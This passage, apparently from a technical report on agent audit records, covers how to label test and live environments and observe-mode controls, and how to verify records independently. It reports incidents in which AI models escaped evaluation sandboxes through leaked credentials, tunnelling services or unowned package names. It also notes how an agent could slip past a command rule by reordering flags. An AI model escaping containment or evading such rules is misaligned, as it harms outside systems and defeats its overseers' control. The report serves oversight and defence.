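  "corrects": 1, "applies_from": "2026-10-07T09:10:03Z",
  "actual_environment":   ["live", "payments engineer"],
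  "credential_type":      ["production", "payments engineer"],
  "reason": "live key found in staging settings"}

{"entry": 4, "written": "2026-10-09T11:42:00Z", "run": "r-142", "type": "correction",
  "corrects": 2, "applies_from": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z",
  "target_real":          ["yes", "payments engineer"],
  "confirmed_effect":     ["340.00 usd paid to customer", "settlement report"],
  "reason": "refund matched to settlement report"}
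```

An auditor who opened this record on October 8 would find two entries and know that nobody had established whether the refund was real. By October 10, the same auditor could see that the customer had received her money, that the shop had meant the run to be a simulation, and who had discovered the mistake. The intended and stated environments need no correction, because the shop did intend a simulation and told the agent it was in one. The field names are illustrative, and a working version would also need to record whether any control blocked the action or only logged it.

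Records this detailed take little storage. Sharif estimates that an entry with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes, so the 1,881 actions of the Mythos 5 run would fill less than 4 megabytes. The harder part is finding out which targets are real, although for a tool like the shop's refund tool, an engineer can do that once for each credential.

### What current formats record

Two of the most detailed proposals for agent records are internet drafts written by individuals. Internet drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They are valid for at most six months and, according to their cover text, should be cited only as "work in progress". Neither proposal is a standard, although Sharif's lists "Standards Track" as its intended status.

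Sharif's first version, from March 2026, requires eleven fields in every entry, including `agent_id`, `action_type`, `outcome` and `trust_level`, which indicates how well the agent has proved its identity. The August version adds a twelfth required field, `record_phase`, for whether the entry was written before, during or after the action, and an optional one, `recording_component`. Neither version has a field for the environment.

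The August version includes a worked example in which a payment agent transfers £500. The entry names the tool, `payment_transfer`, and its server. It lists the `authorization` as "bearer_token" and the `outcome` as "success", which the format defines as an action that completed as intended. All of these values could be the same if the token belonged to a test account. The format also replaces the request's details with a hash, so a reader could not use them to tell whether the transfer was real.

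*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) provides an `environment` map, a group of named fields that describes where the agent was running. It holds a working directory (`working-dir`), the state of the version control system (`vcs`) and a list called `sandboxes`. The list contains only the file paths where sandboxes are mounted, so it is evidence of a boundary but doesn't describe what was inside it. The map also covers the whole session and has no timestamps, so it can't show a change partway through.

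The draft's format has no field for whether a record came from an evaluation. This omission is odd because one of the draft's seven goals is to help detect agents whose performance differs between evaluation and deployment, and an analyst can't do that without knowing which records came from an evaluation.

Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, documents the audit records it writes for agents in its sandboxes. The `resource_id` field gives the target, such as a host and port. For the refund, it would hold the payment service's address whether the agent used a test key or a live one. Every entry from a sandbox can carry a `sandbox_id`, which a hurried reader might take to mean that the action had no real effects. The ID persists when the sandbox restarts, so it could cover a run with a test key on Monday and one with a live key on Tuesday. Docker leaves out prompts, the agent's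 output and parameter values. That protects privacy, but the record then contains neither the $340 nor what the operators told the agent about its environment. A separate field, `enforcement_mode`, shows whether Docker's policy was in force.

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes the logs of Inspect, the institute's framework for evaluating models. The log has a `sandbox` field for the evaluation and for each sample, which is one attempt at one task. This field gives the type of sandbox and, optionally, a configuration file. The `revision` field records the version of the source code and whether it had changes that weren't committed to version control. If it had no such changes, a reader can retrieve the configuration file and see which network policy the evaluators intended, though the policy in force may have been different.

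Inspect also logs individual commands, but the label it gives them can mislead. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, running a command or reading or writing a file in the sandbox produces an event of type `sandbox`. An agent that broke into a real company by running a command in its container would therefore leave an entry labelled "sandbox".

Inspect handles corrections better than the other formats. Its `log_updates` field records later edits to a log's tags and metadata, with the author, the time and an optional reason. The software computes the current values from the originals plus the edits. Evaluators can also mark a sample as invalid, and this is documented in the same way. A `config_updates` field records changes made during a run, such as a new time limit. An environment label could use the same mechanism, but the log is an ordinary file, so someone with access to it could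 still overwrite it entirely.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software reports its activity, comes closest to having a label for test and live systems. Its *Deployment* specification defines the attribute `deployment.environment.name`, with the well-known values "development", "production", "staging" and "test". If one of these applies, software that sets the attribute must use it; otherwise it may use a custom value. The attribute is only "Recommended", so omitting it breaks no rule. It describes the software that sends the log, not the systems that software acts on, so the shop's staging copy would report "staging" even while it paid out real money.

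The attribute also does not affect a service's identity, so services named `frontend` in staging and production count as the same service. A report that totals refunds by service name would mix simulated refunds with real ones unless its author remembered to separate them.

None of these formats has a dedicated field for the actual environment, for whether a credential was test or production, or for whether a target was real. They differ in what else they leave out:

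| Format | Closest fields | Other facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif, August version | `tool_server`, `authorization`, `outcome`, `config_hash`, `recording_component` | Intended environment, isolation, network policy; the instructions appear only as a hash |
| Birkholz and colleagues | `working-dir`, `vcs`, `sandboxes`, `recording-agent` | Intended environment, network policy, any effect beyond the tool's reply |
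| Docker | `sandbox_id`, `resource_id`, `policy_rule` | Intended and stated environment, configuration hash |
| UK AISI, Inspect logs | `sandbox`, `revision`, `config_updates`, `log_updates` | Network policy, except through the configuration file; confirmed effect |
| OpenTelemetry | `deployment.environment.name` | Everything except a name for the environment, usually the intended one |

Developers could fill many of these gaps now by adding their own fields. Birkholz and colleagues allow extra fields in the `environment` map, Sharif's format allows them in an entry's `action_detail`, and Inspect accepts free-form metadata. These additions help an outside auditor much less than the team that makes them, because each team will choose its own field names, which the auditor's software will not recognize.

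The values need agreed definitions too. For web tasks, Zhong and colleagues record whether a run used "live" mode, in which the website responds while the agent works, or "replay" mode, which plays back a recording. Some of their tasks come from WebArena, whose websites are copies that researchers host. Someone checking whether a run could have harmed outsiders would count a "live" run on those copies as simulated.

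### Test markers in older message formats

Other industries have long marked test messages. The Common Alerting Protocol, a format for emergency warnings, requires every alert to have a `status` of "Actual", "Exercise", "System", "Test" or "Draft". Designated participants should act on an exercise, while everyone should disregard a test. This distinction is useful for agents too. A drill in which a company's real security staff respond to an agent's simulated attack is an exercise, and a true-or-false field could not express that.

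Hospitals exchange patient data in HL7 messages. Version 2 of that standard requires each message to carry a processing code: P for production, T for training or D for debugging. A receiving system can reject a message whose code it doesn't support, which can keep a training message that reaches a hospital's production system from changing a patient's medical record. A payment service could offer the same protection by letting clients mark requests as tests and refusing any marked request that arrives with a live key.

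FIX, the protocol that banks and brokers use for trading, has a weaker marker. `TestMessageIndicator` is an optional true-or-false field that appears only in the logon message that opens a session. A single order copied from the session's log therefore doesn't include the marker, much as the shop's refund line didn't include the type of key.

A mandatory marker in every message removes the ambiguity of a missing field. But the marker records only the sender's intention, and it works only if the sender and receiver interpret it the same way. On February 6, 2018, the US National Tsunami Warning Center sent a routine monthly test. AccuWeather's phone app passed it on as a real tsunami warning to people along the East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. The text included the word "test", and some people realized there was no danger once they opened the notification.

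AccuWeather blamed the message's machine-readable codes, which it said were those of a real warning. The National Weather Service, which runs the warning center, replied that its investigation had found the message coded as a test. Both accounts could be right only if the message contained conflicting codes. In either case, a program that read the codes treated the message as a real warning, though a person who read the whole text understood it was a test.

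An agent's record can contain the same kind of conflict, for instance when the instructions describe a simulation but the credential is a production key. If the shop's reporting software checked only the instructions, it would file the $340 refund as a test. The software should compare the two fields and pass the run to a person when they conflict.

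## Recording whether a control blocked an action or only logged it

An auditor who knows that a refund run was live still can't tell from the word "deny" in its record whether the customer got her money. Suppose the shop forbids refunds above $200, and a gateway between the agent and the payment service checks each request against that rule. If the agent requests $340, the gateway records "deny" in both enforcing and observe mode. In enforcing mode it also blocks the request, but in observe mode it passes the request on and the customer gets her $340.

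Observe mode is also called dry run, report-only or permissive mode. It produces a simulated decision about what may be a real action. To interpret the decision, a reader also needs to know the control's mode and whether the action went ahead.

### One command in two modes

AI Agent Assembly's *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode* documents both modes for an open-source gateway that checks agents' actions against a policy. The first rule in its sample policy denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Suppose a coding agent runs `rm -rf reports` in a developer's project:

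| Step | Enforcing mode | Observe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Rule matched | Deny commands containing `rm -rf` | The same |
| Decision written | Deny | `shadow_decision` of "deny", with `dry_run: true` |
| Reply to the agent | An error | The command's normal result |
| The `reports` folder | Still there | Deleted |

The sample policy's second rule redacts text that looks like an Amazon or GitHub access key. In observe mode, the gateway gives the agent the unredacted text. The audit entry records that the rule matched but includes neither the original nor the redacted text. This avoids storing another copy of a secret, but an investigator can't tell from the entry which key to replace. If a rule requires approval, observe mode lets the action proceed without asking anyone. The entry shows that a reviewer would have received the request, but nobody knows what the reviewer would have decided.

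Agent Assembly also calls observe mode "sandbox mode", although it has no boundary around the agent and no stand-ins for real systems. It compares the mode to the database command ROLLBACK, which is misleading because ROLLBACK undoes a transaction's changes, whereas observe mode leaves the agent's changes in place. A comment in the quick-start guide describes the mode as "zero risk to running agents", which is true in that the policy can't interrupt their work, but the policy doesn't protect the files they work on either.

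The mode can change during a run. When an operator switches to enforcing mode, the change applies from the next check, and any action that has already passed its check goes ahead. A setting for one agent, which the program that registers the agent can supply, also overrides the policy's setting. A policy file that specifies "enforce" is therefore weak evidence that the gateway blocked a particular command. The gateway should record each decision together with the mode it applied.

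### What a "deny" proves

A control can be enforcing or observing in either a live run or a simulation, and "deny" proves something different in each case:

| | Enforcing mode | Observe mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Live run** | The control refused an action that could have affected real systems or people. | The agent attempted a forbidden action on a live system, and the control let it through. |
| **Simulation** | The rule matched and the control refused the action in the test setup. No real system was at risk. | The rule matched, but the control stopped nothing. Any effect was on a stand-in. |

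Suppose the shop reports that its controls denied 1,000 forbidden actions last year. Of these records, 800 come from live runs in observe mode, 150 from simulations in enforcing mode and 50 from live runs in enforcing mode. Only the last 50 show that the controls protected the deployed service. The 150 show that the controls could refuse such actions in a test, and how well that predicts their performance in deployment depends on how closely the test resembled it. The other 800 actions went ahead on live systems because the controls only logged them.

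Some of the 800 may have been harmless, because a draft rule can also match legitimate work, such as an agent using `rm -rf` to clear out a temporary folder. Someone has to review the records to find out, but nobody has a reason to review them if a report counts them all as blocked.

Leaving out observe-mode events causes a different problem. Agent Assembly's command for listing audit events hides them by default so that operators don't see them mixed with live decisions. If the shop used that command, it would see 200 denials, all enforced, although 150 came from simulations. An investigator looking for damage would have to add the `--dry-run-only` option to see the other 800, and that option would hide the 200. The default suits someone counting what the controls stopped, but it hides the records of the actions most likely to have caused real harm.

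If the record of a denial doesn't show whether the control was enforcing or only logging, the safest assumption is that the action went ahead. Unlike the default for an unlabelled environment, this one can stay the same whatever the record is used for. Someone looking for harm should check for effects, and someone claiming that the control worked should have to show that it was enforcing.

### How existing systems mark the mode

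For years, the logs of SELinux, an access-control system in the Linux kernel, did not make clear whether an action had been blocked or only logged. SELinux labels programs and files, and its rules determine which programs may use which files. In permissive mode, it logs violations of those rules without blocking them. An administrator can apply this mode to the whole system or to a single domain, which is a label shared by a group of processes.

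Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* includes two records of the Apache web server trying to access a file that SELinux's rules prohibit. Both contain the words "avc: denied", but SELinux blocked only the first attempt. It allowed the second because an administrator had made Apache's domain permissive. The companion record of the system call (the server's request to the kernel) contains `success=no` for the first attempt and `success=yes` for the second, so someone who searched the logs only for denials would miss the difference.

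In *selinux*, a change to the kernel's code, Smalley (2014) added a `permissive=` field because nobody could tell from a "denied" message whether the kernel had denied access. Smalley explained on the developers' mailing list that the field reflects the permission check and not necessarily the result of the system call. For example, when a program only needs to read a file, the kernel may first check whether the program has a broad power to override file permissions and, if that check fails, try a narrower power that covers reading. The log can then contain an enforced denial even though the program read the file.

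It also matters whether the record gives the system's global mode or the mode of the domain that acted. Android Open Source Project's *Validate SELinux* tells device makers to check the mode with `getenforce`, which prints only the global setting. Finding a single domain's mode requires examining the policy files or running another tool. On a system like Red Hat's second example, `getenforce` could print "Enforcing" while Apache's domain was permissive, so a logger that copied the global setting would wrongly label the denied action as blocked.

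A website's Content Security Policy restricts where its pages may load scripts and other content from. When a page violates the policy, the browser can send a report whose `disposition` field is "enforce" if the browser applied the policy and "report" if it only reported the violation. A site can test new rules by sending a report-only policy alongside an enforced one. If a script violates both, the browser blocks it and sends a report for each. The report for the report-only policy is correctly marked "report", but a reader who saw only that report could wrongly conclude that the script had run.

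A deny decision in Docker's audit records for agents may not mean that the request was blocked. Docker's *Audit record reference* lists three values for `enforcement_mode`: `enforce` means that the organization's policy is in force, `audit` means that Docker records the decision but doesn't enforce policy, and `off` means that governance is inactive. The reference includes a sample record with the decision `AUDIT_DECISION_DENY` and the mode `audit`, which suggests that the request went ahead, but the caption describes it as a request that a deny rule blocked.

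The sample's `policy_source` field may explain this. Its value is `local`, so the rule came from the developer's machine, not the organization. According to Docker's *Organization policies*, local deny rules can further restrict access when an organization's policy is enforced, and local rules also apply without one. If `audit` refers only to the organization's policy, the local rule may well have blocked the request. The caption could also be a mistake. Either way, an auditor would need evidence of the outcome as well as the mode.

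Docker writes outcomes in separate execution records. None of the common fields identifies an individual request across both records, so an auditor may have to match them by session, target and time. When a network request requires approval, Docker blocks it and applies any approval only to later requests. `AUDIT_DECISION_APPROVAL_ALLOW` therefore doesn't mean the original request went through. The record that resolves a network approval also has no `enforcement_mode` field.

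Older records may not include the mode either. An earlier version of Docker's *Audit record reference*, with a sample from May 2026, lists no `enforcement_mode` field. In an August announcement, Docker (2026) promoted its logs as a way to show "what your policy stopped", which describes enforced denials but not those logged in `audit` mode. An absence of denials may also mean little, because Docker's *Audit logs* says these logs don't cover cloud sandboxes.

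The shop could avoid most of these ambiguities by adding four fields to the action entry in its audit record. This version of the $340 refund leaves out the fields for the target and its confirmed effect:

```
{"entry": 2, "written": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z", "run": "r-142", "type": "action",
  "tool": "process_refund", "amount": 34000, "currency": "usd", "reply": "succeeded",
  "rule":          ["no refunds over 200 usd", "gateway"],
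  "decision":      ["deny", "gateway"],
  "control_mode":  ["observe", "gateway"],
  "passed_on":     ["yes", "gateway"]}
```

The `passed_on` field records whether the gateway sent the request to the payment service. If several controls checked the request, the record would need a rule, decision and mode for each. Tallam similarly proposes a single evidence record that connects a decision to what the network, identity, endpoint and data controls did to carry it out. Tallam's design also includes decisions other than allow and deny, such as narrowing an agent's permissions or rolling back an action. These need a mode too, because if a control "narrowed" an agent's permissions in observe mode, the agent still has all of them.

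### Simulated approvals and shadow evaluation

An approval can be simulated even when a real person gives it. In the March 2026 prototype that Waseem and colleagues built, people approved requests for imaginary graphics processors, so refusing a request withheld nothing. Other refusals on the same platform were real. To test access control, the researchers attempted operations that a user's role or organisation did not permit, and the software rejected them. The platform's audit trail could therefore contain both enforced denials of access and denials of imaginary processors, and recording a single mode for the whole platform would describe one of them wrongly.

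Waseem and colleagues had no real scheduler to test, so they could not show whether a user whose request was rejected could still have started a job on a real cluster. They also found that their development version wrote audit messages to the console while the deployed version used structured logging, and they had to reconcile the two. A team that checks for a mode field only in development could find out after an incident that its deployed version logs differently.

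In observe mode, the agent's action takes effect even if the control decides to block it, whereas in a shadow run, the candidate's actions have no effect whatever the control decides. In April 2026, Qin and colleagues described a shadow executor that compares a new robot skill module with the active one on their outputs and on policy and other governance signals.

Tests in isolation detected no cases of unstable retrying, while the shadow stage found eight per randomized repetition of the experiment, plus 17 more cases in which the module had drifted in ways that mattered to policy. These results are useful for deciding whether to activate a module. They don't show that a control would have stopped the module in service, because the module never had control of the simulated robot. Qin and colleagues present their results as evidence that governing upgrades is a measurable problem, not as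 a complete solution.

They calculated that without the shadow stage, the share of activated modules leading to unsafe behaviour would rise from zero to 6.2%. For most of this analysis, they used recordings from the full system to work out what would have happened with the stage removed. They acknowledge that this misses any change in behaviour caused by the removal itself, a limitation that also applies to observe mode. When they reran two of the reduced versions on five repetitions, the results differed from the calculations by less than two percentage points.

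That is reassuring for their robot modules, but a language-model agent may react much more strongly to a refusal. Counting the denials in an observe-mode log is also a calculation from a recording, and the control refused nothing while that recording was made. Under enforcement, the coding agent would have received an error when it tried `rm -rf reports`. It might have given up, or repeated the command 20 times and produced 20 denials. It might also have tried `rm -fr reports`, which deletes the same folder but doesn't contain the forbidden text. Observe mode can show which commands a rule matches, but not whether an agent would find a way around the rule.

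### The case for observe mode, and its main risk

Observe mode is still the best way to find out whether a new rule would interrupt legitimate work. A policy's author can't foresee everything agents do in an ordinary week, and a rule that wrongly blocks a customer's refund does harm too. The Android Open Source Project's *Write SELinux policy* recommends permissive mode while developers write the policy for a new device, partly so this work doesn't hold up other tasks. It recommends that manufacturers then refine the policy before public release and switch to enforcing mode.

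Agent Assembly recommends a similar process for agents in production. An operator runs a new policy in observe mode for about a week, reviews the would-be denials, adjusts the rules and tries them again before enforcing them. Agent Assembly also describes an automatic check that runs an agent in observe mode whenever someone proposes a code change, and rejects the change if the policy would have denied any action. Both are good uses of the mode, but Android's observing phase comes before public release. An agent in production may already be working with customers' money, and any forbidden actions it takes during the week of observation take effect.

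The larger risk is that nobody ends the trial. Switching Agent Assembly to enforcing mode takes a one-line change, but someone has to remember to make it. Until then nothing breaks, so users have no reason to complain. The warning that the policy is not in force appears only once, when the agent starts. As of May 2026, the dashboard had a summary card, but its developers had not yet connected the button for turning on enforcement. The card's mock-up shows 47 would-be denials in 24 hours, 31 of them from the `rm -rf` rule. On a live system, the gateway would have let those 31 forbidden commands through.

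A team can reduce this risk by giving each trial an owner and an end date, and having software alert the owner if the policy is still in observe mode after that date. It can also decide rule by rule which actions are safe to allow during the trial. Mistakenly blocking a file deletion usually delays a developer by a few minutes, while a mistaken deletion may be permanent, so that rule should normally be enforced from the start. In Agent Assembly, the mode applies to a whole policy or to an agent, so putting an experimental rule in observe mode would also stop a deletion rule in the same policy from being enforced. The team could first test the whole policy in a simulation, where allowing forbidden actions harms nobody. But the simulation would cover only situations the testers had thought to include, and a trial on live traffic might still reveal legitimate work that the rules would block.

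## Checking the recorded environment against independent evidence

In the shop's sample record, the actual environment stayed "unknown" for two days, until an engineer happened to find a live key in the staging settings. To catch such mistakes reliably, a shop has to check for them using evidence from somewhere other than the settings file, the prompt or the agent.

Anthropic concluded in July that several checks could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Either company could have tested every internet path before the runs, watched the logs during them, or reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards, and each of these checks catches different mistakes.

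### Before the run

To test the network paths, an engineer tries to contact her own server on the public internet from every machine in the test, using a web request, a name lookup and a direct connection to an IP address. She then reads that server's log, because a request can reach the server even when no reply comes back.

She also needs to search the task's files for credentials and try each one, since Mythos 5 got out that way.

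A path test covers only the routes that somebody thought to try, so it would not have found the unknown vulnerability that OpenAI's agents exploited. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends having the model under test look for such flaws. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, which would contain the model if it escaped the first. Anthropic also wants the model to keep trying for a long time, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a few attempts could easily miss a rare escape. This test is more demanding than a checklist, but a model that fails to escape during it may still escape later.

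The shop's refund agent needs a different check. Its firewall has to allow connections to the payment service, so a path test would give the same result with a test key or a live one. The shop must instead compare the key's type with the intended environment before the agent starts.

Checks on invented names can easily miss real sites. Irregular's engineers missed an obscure real domain, and a search for exact matches would have been too narrow anyway. In one run, Irregular reports, a model went to another site with a somewhat similar name and found credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

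Package names matter as well as domains. In the Mythos 5 task, a setup document had instructions for the invented firm's developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The danger was that nobody owned the name, so the agent could register it. A check for an existing owner would have passed that name. The tester could have prevented this by registering the package first. For domains, the safest choice is a name ending in ".test" or ".example", which nobody can register. But such a name reveals to the agent that it is in a test, which testers often want to avoid.

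### During the run

A log of egress, the traffic leaving a test environment, is useful only if it records all of that traffic and the agent cannot alter it. A log kept on the agent's container meets neither condition. The log is better kept at the outer edge of the test network, on a machine for which the agent has no credentials.

If a test should have no internet access, Anthropic's August guidance permits one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. A simple alert can detect traffic to anywhere else, and the operator can then stop the run.

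Software that judges an agent's actions is less able to distinguish real attacks from simulated ones. Anthropic took the hacking classifiers that guard its released models and ran them on the transcripts of its three July incidents. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Each flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers would have stopped the attacks, but they would also have stopped a properly isolated test.

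Anthropic also tested the classifier that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agents and is instructed to allow intended capture-the-flag work. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic attributes the low rate to the research model's run looking unusually like an ordinary exercise. An egress alert would still have detected the activity, because the research model was scanning thousands of public addresses.

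Egress alerts work less well when the test needs internet access. AISI caught its incident through unusual data transfers, but alerts for such transfers can miss an action that needs little traffic, such as logging in with someone else's token. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service, which relays traffic between a private machine and the internet. An egress log would show the relay's address but not who was at the other end.

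The log would not help with the shop's live key either, because encryption hides the key from anyone watching the network.

Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks flagged actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the July incidents. It built the monitors in response to those incidents, so this result is weaker evidence that they would catch escapes by routes nobody has seen yet.

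### After the run

Once a run is over, an auditor can compare its record with records that other parties kept. For the refund agent, the most useful are the payment service's own lists of live and test refunds. The comparison has to go in both directions:

| Agent's record | Service's live list | Service's test list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Refund | Nothing | The refund was real, whatever label the run carries |
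| Refund | Nothing | Refund | The refund was simulated |
| Refund | Nothing | Nothing | A local stand-in answered, or the request never arrived |
| Nothing | Refund | Nothing | The agent's record is incomplete, or someone else used the key |

An auditor who started only from the agent's record would miss the case in the last row. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a similar example with invented records. A company's mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three. The log may be missing an entry, or a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account. If the shop issued a separate key for every run, it could trace an unexplained refund to the run that made it.

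The auditor should also check whether the agent used credentials that nobody issued for the test. When Mythos 5 used a security company's leaked credentials, the logins would have appeared in that company's logs, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular could access. These records are the best evidence of real effects and the hardest to obtain. The affected organisation may not know to look for them, and it may delete its logs before anyone asks. The tester may also be reluctant to share a transcript full of attack methods. Irregular proposes that companies agree on how to share such evidence before they need it.

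A run's label depends on what it could have done, which comparing records of its actions may not show. If the connection was open but the agent never used it, there are no records of its use to match, so the auditor also needs the results of the path test or the firewall's rules.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found six affected runs but missed transcripts of other runs with internet access, including the January run. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent to do the search because of the number of runs and because it wanted to disclose quickly.

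A more careful agent might have found the missing set, but this way of choosing runs has a general problem. Anthropic was looking for runs whose actual environment differed from what people believed about it, yet it used a belief about the environment to decide where to look. The first runs this method leaves out are those that everyone wrongly believes to be sealed off, which are the most important to examine.

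The later search did not depend on that belief. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. They came from the company's Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to security, training environments, and the logs of subagents (helpers started by another agent). A first stage scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

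Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began the scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the scan was needed to find them. Because they were already known, the incidents are a useful test of the method, which found all four, including the January incident. The test is small, however, since a search with only an even chance of recognising each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time.

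The search could also have missed a run whose transcript showed no sign of internet access, for example because a program the agent started had connected silently. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out less severe cases. In August, Anthropic said an earlier review of its internal evaluations had found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

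There was probably an easier way to find the January run. The early Opus 4.6 escaped by the same route as the research model, in the same partner's test environment. Once Anthropic knew about that route in July, a list of every run on the same infrastructure would have led to the January run. Making that list requires a record of which machines and network each run used, and Irregular was better placed than Anthropic to keep one. The Next Web points out that almost no other developer could search on Anthropic's scale, so for most companies such a record matters more than a better search.

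### How many runs to sample

A company that can't review every run can review a random sample. Suppose a fraction r of its runs is affected. The chance that one randomly chosen run is unaffected is 1 − r, and the chance that all n runs in a sample are unaffected is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected run, that product must be 0.05, which gives:

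n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

If r is 1 in 10,000, Irregular's figure, then n is about 30,000. That rate is an upper limit, so n could be higher.

The formula assumes that the pool is much larger than the sample. That assumption does not hold for Anthropic's July pool, which contained six known affected runs among 141,006. Reviewers would have needed to read about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the pool, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six.

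These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every case they see. If they recognise only half, r is effectively halved and the sample has to double to about 60,000. Reviewers may miss cases because the signs often come late in a long run. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about its training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

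Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 5% sample would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of the seven affected runs. The January run was not in the July pool, so no sample from that pool could have included it.

Reviewers can sample far fewer runs if they look for the open connection instead of the attack. The faulty setup was much more common than the attacks, since most runs of the test with the shared domain name never left the simulated network. If 1 run in 100 had an open connection, a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including one. An automated path test could check that many runs in a day, or check them all. Reviewers should also sample runs from every test scenario and every network, because a configuration error usually affects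 all the runs that share a setup.

### Who should write the record

Zhao's central argument is that nobody can check a claim about an agent until the claim names its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. All of this, together with a rule for reaching a verdict, has to be fixed before anyone looks at the evidence. "Our tests never touch real money" fails this requirement. The shop could rewrite it as follows:

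| Element | The shop's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3 of the testing rules: a run labelled "simulated" may not send requests to the live payment service |
| Scope | Every run labelled "simulated" from September 1 to 30 |
| Records and writers | Run records, by the launcher; key assignments, by the program that attaches keys; live requests, by the payment service |
| Decision rule | One live request from a labelled run contradicts the claim. The claim is supported only if the service's list is complete and every request on it came from somewhere else. Otherwise the claim is undecidable |

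A single well-documented live refund by a simulated run would contradict the claim that the agent's simulated runs made no live refunds in September. Supporting the claim takes a record that would have shown any such refund, and Zhao proves that the operator's own log can't be that record. The log would be identical whether the runs made no live refunds or made one that the log left out, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first case and "supported" would be wrong in the second, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

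The proof uses a simple model in which the operator may omit actions but never invents them, and independent writers are always accurate. Real records don't always fit this model. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found spoofed transcripts, and a stand-in can fill a log with refunds that nobody received. Comparing records in both directions handles many of these cases, but Zhao has not yet tested the method on a real agent.

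Zhao accepts another team in the same company, such as the one that runs the mail gateway, as an independent writer. That degree of independence is enough to catch honest mistakes, which most of the 2026 cases seem to have been, but it is less convincing when the company has a reason to hide something. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly want the service that keeps the audit records to be separate from the agent, and they acknowledge that their design fails if the operators in every role collude.

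Having separate parties write the records doesn't help if they share a mistaken belief, as Anthropic and Irregular did about the network. Two records based on that belief would have agreed, and both would have been wrong. The record of the actual environment should therefore be based on measurements, such as a path test or the network provider's log.

### What signatures and attestation prove

A digital signature shows that whoever held a particular key approved a record and that nobody has changed it since. Neither a signature nor a hash chain can show whether a label in the record is correct, or whether there are entries the software never wrote.

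Zhao cites a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues that tested this. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is expected, because a hash chain protects whatever entries the software writes, including false ones.

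A transparency log is a register that only allows new entries to be added and issues a receipt for each one. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that once a record is registered, nobody can deny that it existed or what it contained at the time. If Anthropic had registered its January run, the receipt would have proved in August what the company had recorded in January, whether or not that record was accurate. Registration also reduces privacy, since even a receipt for a bare hash reveals that some interaction took place.

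Hardware attestation provides evidence about the machine. A security chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key that the software can't read. A verifier compares the hashes with a list of expected values. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, this kind of evidence supports a claim about what was running, and in what configuration, when a recorded action took place.

An auditor could use attestation to confirm that the shop ran the approved version of its refund agent. But the live key would not change the result if it was loaded separately from the measured software, as is usual. The result also depends on where the expected values came from. A container that already had an open connection would pass if an engineer had copied the values from it, but might fail if she had derived them from a written plan that required a closed network. That failure would alert the auditor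 to the open connection.

Evidence about the agent's machine does not cover the machine at the other end of the connection. The shop could also have its imitation payment service attest to its own software, which would show that a known imitation had answered. Even then, the imitation might pass requests on to the live service, or the agent might reach another system that attests to nothing. Attestation would give good evidence about that one target, but the shop would still need the path test and the egress log for everything else.

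### New requirements for evaluators

On August 31, Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. They apply in full when a partner runs security evaluations with its own test software, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. Customers who use its models with the normal safeguards are exempt. In the August post, Anthropic called the practices "best practices" and said it had asked partners to commit to them. By September 9, it was describing them as requirements that partners must meet before such tests.

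Besides the isolation and escape tests, evaluators should verify the configuration before every evaluation, keep the keys for the model's service outside the test environment and confirm that each task can be solved. A monitor that knows the scope of the exercise should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If it detects a violation, it should alert a person and end the run. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

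In prompts, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. The instruction remains valid either way. It also gives a logging program no statement about the environment to copy, so a record of the stated environment might correctly read "not stated".

These practices address most of the known causes of the Irregular incidents. However, Anthropic does not specify in its published text who should verify the configuration, how to document the result or how long to keep the network logs. An evaluator could follow every practice and still be unable to prove a year later that a particular run was isolated. Requiring a signed path-test result for each run, with the tester's name, would provide much of the missing evidence with little extra work.

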